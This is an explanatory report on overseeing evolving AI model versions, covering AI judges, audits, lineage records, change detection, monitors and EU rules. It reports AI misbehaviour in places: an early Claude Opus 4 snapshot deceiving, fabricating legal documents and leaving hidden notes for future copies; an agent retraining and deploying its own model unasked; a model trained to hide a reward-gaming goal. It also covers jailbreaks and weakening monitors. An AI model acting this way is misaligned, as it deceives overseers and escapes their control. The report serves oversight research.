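In a second task, the system wrote rules for cleaning training text. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1% over 18 tests, up from 40.2%. Almost nine-tenths of this gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the original model had scored close to random guessing. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The system also designed reinforcement learning methods, the best of which beat GRPO by 3.6 to 12.5 points on five mathematics tests.

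Human knowledge in the system's library mainly saved time. Without the library, the system improved slowly at first on a circle-packing puzzle but later reached a productive pace. In the attention task, about half of all designs drew on the library and only 10% were new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, 7% were new.

AI judgment was part of the criterion in all three tasks. For text cleaning, a model rated samples before and after cleaning, and those ratings determined which rules were kept. For attention, the score combined benchmark results with a model's ratings of each design's complexity, efficiency and originality. The formula compressed differences between high benchmark scores, so the model's ratings counted for more as the search went on. Xu and colleagues intended this, but it made later choices depend more on how well the model could judge designs.

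### AI systems as judges of candidates

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests that kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

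Before discussion, even the researchers agreed with each other on such questions only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the preferred proposal in 77% of the final 92 pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

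These differences grow when a judge makes several choices. Suppose eight proposals compete in a knockout tournament, and the judge picks the better of any two with the same accuracy each time. The best proposal has to win three rounds. It wins the tournament 46% of the time if the judge is 77% accurate and 22% of the time if the judge is 60% accurate, compared with 12.5% for a random draw.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. A search usually has to choose between proposals that answer the same question. Baig and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had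 enough resources to form a considered opinion, so both might do better with more time.

A judge may also reward good writing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in chance of success. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 studies by AI agents, where reviewers that executed the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers reading only the text had missed.

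#### Preference for their own output

AI judges can also be biased towards their own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. The bias does most harm on tasks that people still do better than AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

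When a model scores candidates by different authors, a bias toward its own work can change which one is chosen. If a human-written scaffold deserves 75 points and one written by the model deserves 70, a six-point bonus reverses the choice. The bonus could also lift a version over the minimum score for release. If the model wrote all the candidates, a fixed bonus would raise every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

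In the Anthropic study, the same model wrote the training methods and, as the monitor, approved the code. The evaluator's benchmarks limited the harm this could do, because a method that the monitor wrongly approved still had to raise the scores.

### Decisions that people can keep

People can't review every version without slowing the search to their own pace. They can still control the selection criterion, the held-out tests and the permission to deploy, which takes less time because they don't have to decide on each version.

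To check the criterion, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before admitting it. For five benchmarks, that is about 250 items, or perhaps a day or two of work, whether the agents then try ten methods or a thousand. The work increases if the agents find a loophole, because people must then stop the search, repair the test and rescore the old versions. Anticipating a loophole takes less work. Chen and colleagues set their limit on refusals in advance because they expected agents to use refusals as a shortcut.

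Keeping the held-out tests from the agents adds almost no running time. In the Anthropic study, the data was stored under a separate user account that the agents could not read. However, the agents lose information that might have helped them, and people have to write new tests after using the old ones to make a choice. For an unfamiliar failure, writing a good test could easily take longer than the 48-hour search.

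**Permission to deploy.** An agent that can both train and deploy a model can put a new version into service without permission. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent had to fix an application that gave wrong answers. Without being told to, the agent retrained the underlying model and replaced the original with the new version. The same model powered future copies of the agent, so the change affected them too. Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent may change a model and who approves the result.

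Approval causes the longest delay of the three. If a search produces a new winner every two days and a thorough review takes two weeks, seven winners will appear during each review. The developer can leave six of them unreleased, shorten the review, or rely on the review of one version when releasing another.

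## How far an audit of one version covers the others

A developer who releases one version based on an audit of another assumes that the two are alike in whatever the auditors were looking for. An audit investigates one version broadly for unwanted behaviour or goals, going beyond a single benchmark. Few developers could audit every candidate, so they have to rely on some assumption of this kind. It can fail because versions with equal scores can behave differently in situations nobody tested. Sibling versions, which share an ancestor, training data or method, can also share a flaw, so agreement among ten of them is hardly better evidence than the answer of one.

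### Equal scores, different behaviour

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Google researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same code and data, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the standard test, with a spread of roughly 0.1 points, but their accuracy varied far more on corrupted copies of the pictures, such as blurred or pixelated ones. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. Such a procedure doesn't determine how those models behave outside that test.

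*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a system for detecting eye disease whose accuracy on a new type of camera depended on the random seed used in training. In a system for recognizing skin conditions, the seed affected accuracy for particular skin types but not overall accuracy.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models, ten at each of five small sizes. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text.) Models of the same size had similar accuracy, except in two runs where training had become unstable. But models with equal accuracy often answered the same question differently, and agreement between their answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

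The most direct evidence about safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the pretraining seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sent each model about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

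| What two models share | Correlation between their records | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

The jailbreaks that work on a model depend much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on another version from the same run 67% of the time, but on a version from a different run only 27% of the time. A developer who defends against the most effective attack found on one version may leave the next version vulnerable to a different attack.

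Models trained from the same seed can still differ. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The resulting models were only slightly more alike (0.844) than models from different seeds, because small differences in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic grew during training.

The data explained about half of the variation in how often models failed overall. Even so, a developer who compared two datasets by testing one model from each would have ranked them wrongly 23% of the time.

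These were small models from one family, and the program that labelled the answers missed many refusals. But the gap between same-run and different-run models also appeared at two smaller sizes, with different safety data, and in 1,200 answers the researchers labelled by hand. Checking it on larger models would take a lot of computation, since pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model once can take about 15,000 processor-hours.

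On this evidence, an audit carries over best between versions that branched off after pretraining, though later training can still make them behave differently. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the repeated safety training runs differed only in the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning leaves more to chance, because the model learns from its own sampled answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports training with two reinforcement learning objectives, three runs each, and measuring how far a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. The results varied more between runs than between objectives. For one objective, the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five copies of a finished model sometimes had substantially different harmfulness scores after further training on the same data.

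### Shared mistakes

If a developer asks ten versions to check a piece of work and all ten approve it, their agreement is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make independent mistakes, using questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

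A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An overseer can't always tell from a model's name and maker which other models are related to it.

If $n$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are equivalent to about $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent models, by the formula given earlier for averaging several measures. With a correlation of 0.2, ten models are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, and adding more models never raises the figure above 5.

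Several studies have measured this correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures it for AI judges that pick the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

| Source | What the models did | Number | Correlation | Worth in independent models |
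|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Judged answers (five small models, two prompts each) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judged answers (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Made rough estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Made forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

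Some of the correlation between models may come from questions that are hard for every model, or from errors in the answer key. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. They also found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed. Adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only about a tenth of an independent judge.

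Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

The correlation can also be low. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with 0.74 for models from the same two companies in the forecasting study. An overseer has to measure the correlation for the relevant kind of mistake before counting agreement as evidence.

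The same problem affects audits carried out by an AI system. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI judges favor output from similar models as well as their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. An auditor built on the same base model as the version it examines may overlook faults they share. Using different kinds of auditors helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a panel of three leading models still voted slightly more accurately than the mixed panel (93.3% compared with 91.5%).

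### Traits that pass through training data

Versions can also come to share a flaw because one of them wrote training data for the others. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can pass in this way even when the data never mentions it. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers.
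3. Delete every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their students chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When a student was trained on numbers from a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, about 10% of its answers to neutral questions were misaligned, ten times the rate in control models. When the training data was reasoning about school mathematics, the figure was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. Neither the researchers nor AI classifiers could reliably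 find the traits in the data.

A theorem in both papers explains how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. In the simplest case, the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, so

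$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and almost always move partly in the same direction, whatever the input is about. This argument fails if the two models start from different weights. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting weights, but not between unrelated models.

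Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original result but found the effect uneven. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for its control, while a Ministral model picked up almost nothing from any teacher.

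Evidence on transfer between unrelated models also conflicts. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between very small models with different starting weights, data and even architectures. They also found it when they trained all the weights. Transfer between different models was much weaker than between copies of one model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

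The risk is thus greatest between versions that share a base model, and developers often train a new version on text from an earlier one with the same base. Discarding a misaligned version does not remove its influence if other versions have already trained on text it generated. An overseer who wants to know which versions an audit covers must therefore find out which weights each version started from and which models generated its training data.

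### How many versions to audit

Suppose a search has produced 3,000 versions, and a developer audits 30 of them, chosen at random, without finding a fault. If a share $p$ of the versions is faulty and an audit always detects the fault, the chance of this result is about

$$(1-p)^{30}$$

This equals 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the developer can rule out only fault rates above that. The next table gives the exact limits for a population of 3,000.

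| Random audits, all without a fault | Faulty versions there could still be | Share of the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 283 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 87 | 2.9% |
| 300 | 28 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.2% |

Real audits miss some faults. If each audit has a 75% chance of catching a fault that is present, the fault rate could still be nearly 13% after 30 audits that find nothing.

These limits hold however closely the versions are related, as long as the developer chooses which ones to audit at random. They do not hold if the developer audits the 30 most recent versions, which may all come from one pretraining run. Suppose ten runs each produced the same number of versions, and every version from one of those runs has the fault. If the developer audits three versions from each run, three of the 30 will be faulty. If all 30 come from a single run, there is only a one-in-ten chance that it is the faulty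 run.

Auditing even a good random sample of versions reveals little about the version with the highest score. If one version in 200 exploits a scoring loophole, as in an earlier example, then 15 of the 3,000 do so, and a random sample of 30 has an 86% chance of including none of them. Yet the top scorer is almost certainly one of those 15. The selected version therefore needs its own audit, as does any runner-up the developer might release instead.

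### What one audit takes

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, which score answers during training by imitating human ratings. One invented flaw was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, which indicated that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits. Finally, they trained it never to admit this aim.

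Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, the organizers showed each team one of the odd behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams found the right answer. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The teams used several methods:

- They talked to the model and listed its quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. Asked why, it gave vague explanations about flavour.
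- They wrote the start of its answer for it, in the form of private notes. It sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.
- They searched the training data for documents that might explain the quirks.
- They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.

All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models. On the fastest team, a single researcher found them in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looking at which features became active. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked just as well. The features were more useful when the model wrote a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for the recipe turned up only other recipes,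 but some of the features active while the model wrote it were about flaws in reward models. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause this behaviour.

That experiment involved only one model and four teams, and the training data contained documents that explained the fault, which auditors can't expect in practice. A later experiment was less encouraging about methods that rely on talking to a model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 and gave it more training against confessing. Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed with the new model. One internal feature still became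 active when the new model exploited the invented flaws, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether auditors who didn't already know the fault would notice it.

Even at 90 minutes each, audits of 3,000 versions would take 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The exercise suggests that an outside auditor who gets only the finished model may miss what someone with the training data would find.

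### An audit of an early version of Claude Opus 4

An audit can also go out of date because training continues after it. In 2025, Anthropic gave the independent evaluator Apollo Research a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 saved before development was complete. Anthropic's system card for the model, published that May, includes Apollo's findings. Most of the tests gave the snapshot strong instructions to pursue a goal. It deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Its actions included fabricating legal documents, leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself and trying to write self-spreading programs.

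Anthropic did not release that snapshot. The company said the snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic had not yet tried to fix when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic then trained later versions to resist such instructions, found no comparably serious problem in its own tests of those versions, and released the final model.

Apollo's warning about the early snapshot was useful, but it did not describe the model that customers received. Assurance about that model came from the developer's own later tests. If Apollo had found nothing wrong with the snapshot, that result would have been just as out of date and easier to mistake for approval of the final version.

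### Auditing only what changed

After thoroughly auditing one version, overseers can concentrate on how later versions differ from it, which researchers call model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this to software development, where reviewers read each change instead of rereading the whole program.

The simplest method is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the answers. A language model can read the pairs of answers and describe any systematic differences, including ones that nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one based on sparse autoencoders. An improved form of the simple approach did about as well and typically found more abstract differences. An overseer who can only send inputs to two versions and read the outputs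 can therefore make a useful comparison.

Other methods compare what happens inside the models. A crosscoder learns one set of features from the internal activity of both versions, so that each feature has a strength in each version. A feature that is strong in one and weak in the other points to something that changed. Earlier, similar comparisons helped explain how narrow training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, and also worked on models with planted "sleeper" behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends the method to models with different architectures, which matters because new releases often change architecture. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that it can still be hard to show that a feature found in a retrained version comes from the retraining.

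Comparisons can miss changes that appear only in particular circumstances. If two versions behave differently on one input in 1,000, a comparison on 500 random inputs has a 61% chance of finding no difference. A change of system prompt can hide even a very large difference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A comparison under the usual prompt would have missed the new preference.

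A comparison also can't reveal a flaw that both versions have, so its value depends on how good the original audit was and whether the two versions are related. The jailbreak study offers an easy way to check whether they are related. Using the results of 50 prompts, Chang and colleagues identified a model's pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. They tested this only on models that had gone through the same kind of safety training, so it may work less well after other changes.

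Changes too small to detect between a version and its parent can add up. Suppose a fully audited version gives harmful answers to 5% of difficult prompts, and the rate rises by half a percentage point with each new version. If each version is tested on 1,000 prompts, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about one point, so comparing a version with its parent would probably not reveal the increase. By the tenth new version, the rate has doubled to 10%. Comparing that version with the audited one would show a difference of about five points, more than four times the standard error.

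## Tracking versions in use: records, monitoring and legal duties

An overseer can compare the tenth new version with the audited one only if they know exactly which version the auditors tested and somebody has kept it. These records matter even more once customers are using the versions, because a fault in one may also be in related versions.

### What an overseer needs

Each version needs an identifier that changes whenever the version does. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. This makes it more reliable than a name such as "spring release", which a developer can keep after editing the prompt. A developer can hash the weights, prompts, tools and code together and record the result in every conversation log. If an agent adds notes to its own prompt, each note produces a new hash, so the developer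 must store the notes too.

Each version also needs a lineage record that names any model used to generate its training data. Every test result should include the hash of the version tested. Otherwise a developer can easily credit a new version with a safety test that only its parent passed.

Releasing a version in stages limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, and a new version leaks personal data in one conversation out of 2,000. A full release would cause about five leaks a day. If only 5% of customers got the new version for the first four days, it would handle about 2,000 conversations and cause one leak on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. A stage this small would probably not reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

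The developer also needs to be able to withdraw a version, which requires keeping an earlier one working and having a way to switch customers back to it. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although restoring the previous version took about a day.

### From complaint to recall

Suppose the shop in the example has made 60 versions of its assistant and runs five of them for different groups of customers. On Monday, a customer complains that the assistant gave her home address to a stranger.

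The log of that conversation contains the hash of version 52. An engineer replays the stranger's messages to version 52 twenty times, and it reveals the address six times. The lineage record lists seven ancestors. The engineer tests the middle one first, halves the range each time, and after three rounds of replays finds that the leak first appears in version 37, the child of version 31. If a version leaks the address 30% of the time, twenty replays have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing the fault. Version 37 added a tool that looks up orders by surname. According to the test records, the last privacy test was on version 31.

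Version 37 has nine descendants, three of them in service. That afternoon the shop switches the customers using those three back to version 31. It also bars version 37 and its descendants from becoming parents, because the search program picks parents from the archive and could otherwise bring the fault back. Version 57 has different ancestors, but it was trained on conversations written by version 44, one of the nine descendants. The shop tests version 57, finds no leak and keeps it in service.

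Without these records, the engineer knows only that "the assistant" leaked an address. She can replay the messages to all five current versions and find the three that leak, but she can't tell which older version is safe to restore, because even one labelled "stable" may descend from version 37. The shop may have to switch the assistant off while she tests old versions one by one. Even if she finds a good one, the search program may pick a faulty version as a parent next month.

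A recall also can't reach copies that the shop doesn't control. If another company had downloaded version 44, the shop could only warn it.

### Rana and Singh's proposal

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for developers of high-impact agents to be required to keep lineage records. Their letter responds to a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on the dangers of AI systems that can evolve. Rana and Singh agree with the warning but argue that regulators can't act on it without a reproducible way to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. They propose assessing five properties. The last column of the table applies these to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which their letter does not discuss.

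| Property | Examples | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | An agent creates new instances by itself | Partly: an agent writes its child's code, but a fixed program runs the search |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions | Yes |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making new tools | Yes |
| Selection pressure | Benchmarks, user engagement, market success, evading controls | Yes, from a benchmark |
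| Access to the environment | Browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots | Limited by a sandbox |

They cite a system called Continual Harness as a reason for urgency. Its agent can revise its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, so there is no natural point between versions for a reviewer to step in.

In their proposal, a lineage record covers system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model), merges, reward models and deployment settings. Including reward models is a good idea, because they help show what the developer was selecting for. Release would then depend on these conditions:

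- Agents cannot obtain cloud computing by themselves.
- Agents cannot deploy themselves without supervision.
- Each agent variant has a digital signature that the developer can revoke.
- Agents run in sandboxes.
- An independent log records high-risk tool calls.
- The agent passes shutdown tests, fixed in advance, of whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

With revocable signatures, the shop's servers could have blocked any version whose signature had been revoked. This protection works only on computers that check signatures.

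Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their letter doesn't explain how to score the five properties or at what level a system would need controls. Most of the release conditions are simple prohibitions or good practices. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an ordinary research system, already has at least three of the properties, so the assessment would need a scoring rule to distinguish it from more dangerous systems.

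### Detecting an unannounced change

Many companies use another firm's model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. They don't have access to the model's weights, so they can't hash them. Providers often offer a fixed, named version, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a provider may still change the software or hardware that runs the model, or alter the model itself to block a new jailbreak.

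Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so a test for changes to the model has to compare averages. Suppose the value for one token varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two averages of 25 requests then has a standard error of about 0.006, so a shift of 0.02 is easy to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports detecting changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities.

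*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case of a user with no special access. Such a user might want to detect changes like fine-tuning, a new system prompt or quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. The most useful test prompts make two continuations almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the weights can change the answer.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every hour, will raise a false alarm about every four days. Even a correct alarm may mean only that the provider has switched to different chips. The user then has to rerun the safety tests to find out whether the change matters.

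If a provider claims to serve an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a user can compare the API with a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes sending each prompt once to the API and several times to the genuine model, then ranking the API's answer among the others by a numerical score. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. With 200 prompts, about 20 of the API's answers should then fall in the lowest tenth, and a count of 45 would be almost six standard deviations above that.

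A dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model, so test prompts need to look like ordinary traffic. The provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it replaces 10% of the answers, the average difference from the genuine model's answers is a tenth of what it would be under full replacement, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many prompts.

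### Checking the monitor again

A monitor is a program that checks a system's conversations or internal activity and raises an alarm when it detects signs of harm. Developers set its alarm threshold using examples from one version, and the same harm may look different in the next.

Suppose a monitor gives harmless conversations an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless conversations and catches 75% of harmful ones. The next version gives more mildly worded harmful answers, so the average score of harmful conversations drops to 2 and the same threshold catches only 37% of them.

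The number of alarms would hardly reveal this. With 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations a day, the expected number of alarms falls from 1,075 to 1,037, and chance alone moves the daily total by about 30. To detect the drop in the catch rate, the developer has to produce harmful conversations with the new version and count how many the monitor catches. With 200 of them, the measured catch rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a drop from 75% to 37% would be obvious. Rerunning the monitor on the old version's conversations would not reveal the drop, because neither the monitor nor those conversations have changed.

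A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is even more closely tied to one version, since retraining can change how the model represents a concept. Training against one detector can also weaken another, as happened in an experiment described earlier. The monitor therefore needs its own entry in the records, with the model version it was last checked on.

A new model can also be ready before the tools for monitoring it. In November 2026, Anthropic was holding back general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improved, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

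### Inferring ancestry without records

When a faulty version has no lineage record, investigators can look for evidence of its ancestry in its weights or its behaviour.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare models' weights to tell whether the models are related. Training produces some similar patterns even in unrelated networks, so their method removes these patterns and compares what remains. On two sets of test models, including GPT-2 models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even after fine-tuning, quantization or pruning (removing less important weights). The method also correctly classified ten public versions of Llama 2, three as related and seven as unrelated. Ten correct answers are limited evidence, though, because a method that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time.

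If one model learned only by imitating another's answers, the method treats the two as unrelated. This is correct about their weights, but it means the method can't trace traits passed on through training data.

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which version is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) finds evidence of this in the geometry of the weights. Suppose a parent has two children, and fine-tuning changed its weights by $a$ in one and by $b$ in the other. These changes are usually almost perpendicular. From the first child, the direction to the parent is $-a$ and the direction to the sibling is $b-a$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, then

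$$\cos(\text{angle}) = \frac{-a \cdot (b-a)}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b-a \rVert} = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert \, \sqrt{2} \, \lVert a \rVert} \approx 0.71$$

The angle is 45 degrees at each child and 90 degrees at the parent. A chain, in which the second version came from the first and the third from the second, also has a right angle, at the second version. Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as release dates, to tell a chain from a parent with two children.

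#### Evidence from behaviour

Other tests need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, by Nikolic and colleagues (2025), presents a test of whether two models choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test identified as parent and descendant were correct, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. If a model with 1,000 descendants were recalled, a test with that detection rate would miss 100 to 200 of them.

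*Stemma* (2026) reduces each answer to one of a limited set of decisions, so that differences in wording matter less. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for several ancestors at once, using 455 models from the sharing site Hugging Face with known family trees up to three generations deep. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also tries to recover the direction of descent, which earlier methods could do only by reading the weights.

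A developer that kept the exact order of its training data can also use it to test whether a suspect model derives from its own. Models memorize recent training examples better than early ones, so *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether the suspect model has memorized the later examples better. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model would match the order only by chance. This is a good reason to keep the training order in the lineage record.

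#### Derivatives of open-weight models

These tests matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Nobody has a complete count of the versions made from these models. In April 2025, Alibaba said that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen series. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, many of which belonged to large family trees of fine-tuned models. A child model's published description tended to be shorter than its parent's.

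Counts like these rely on public models whose makers name the parent model, so they miss versions that a company runs on its own computers and versions whose makers don't say which model they started from.

### When a changed version triggers legal duties

#### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply this rule to changed models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block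 market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

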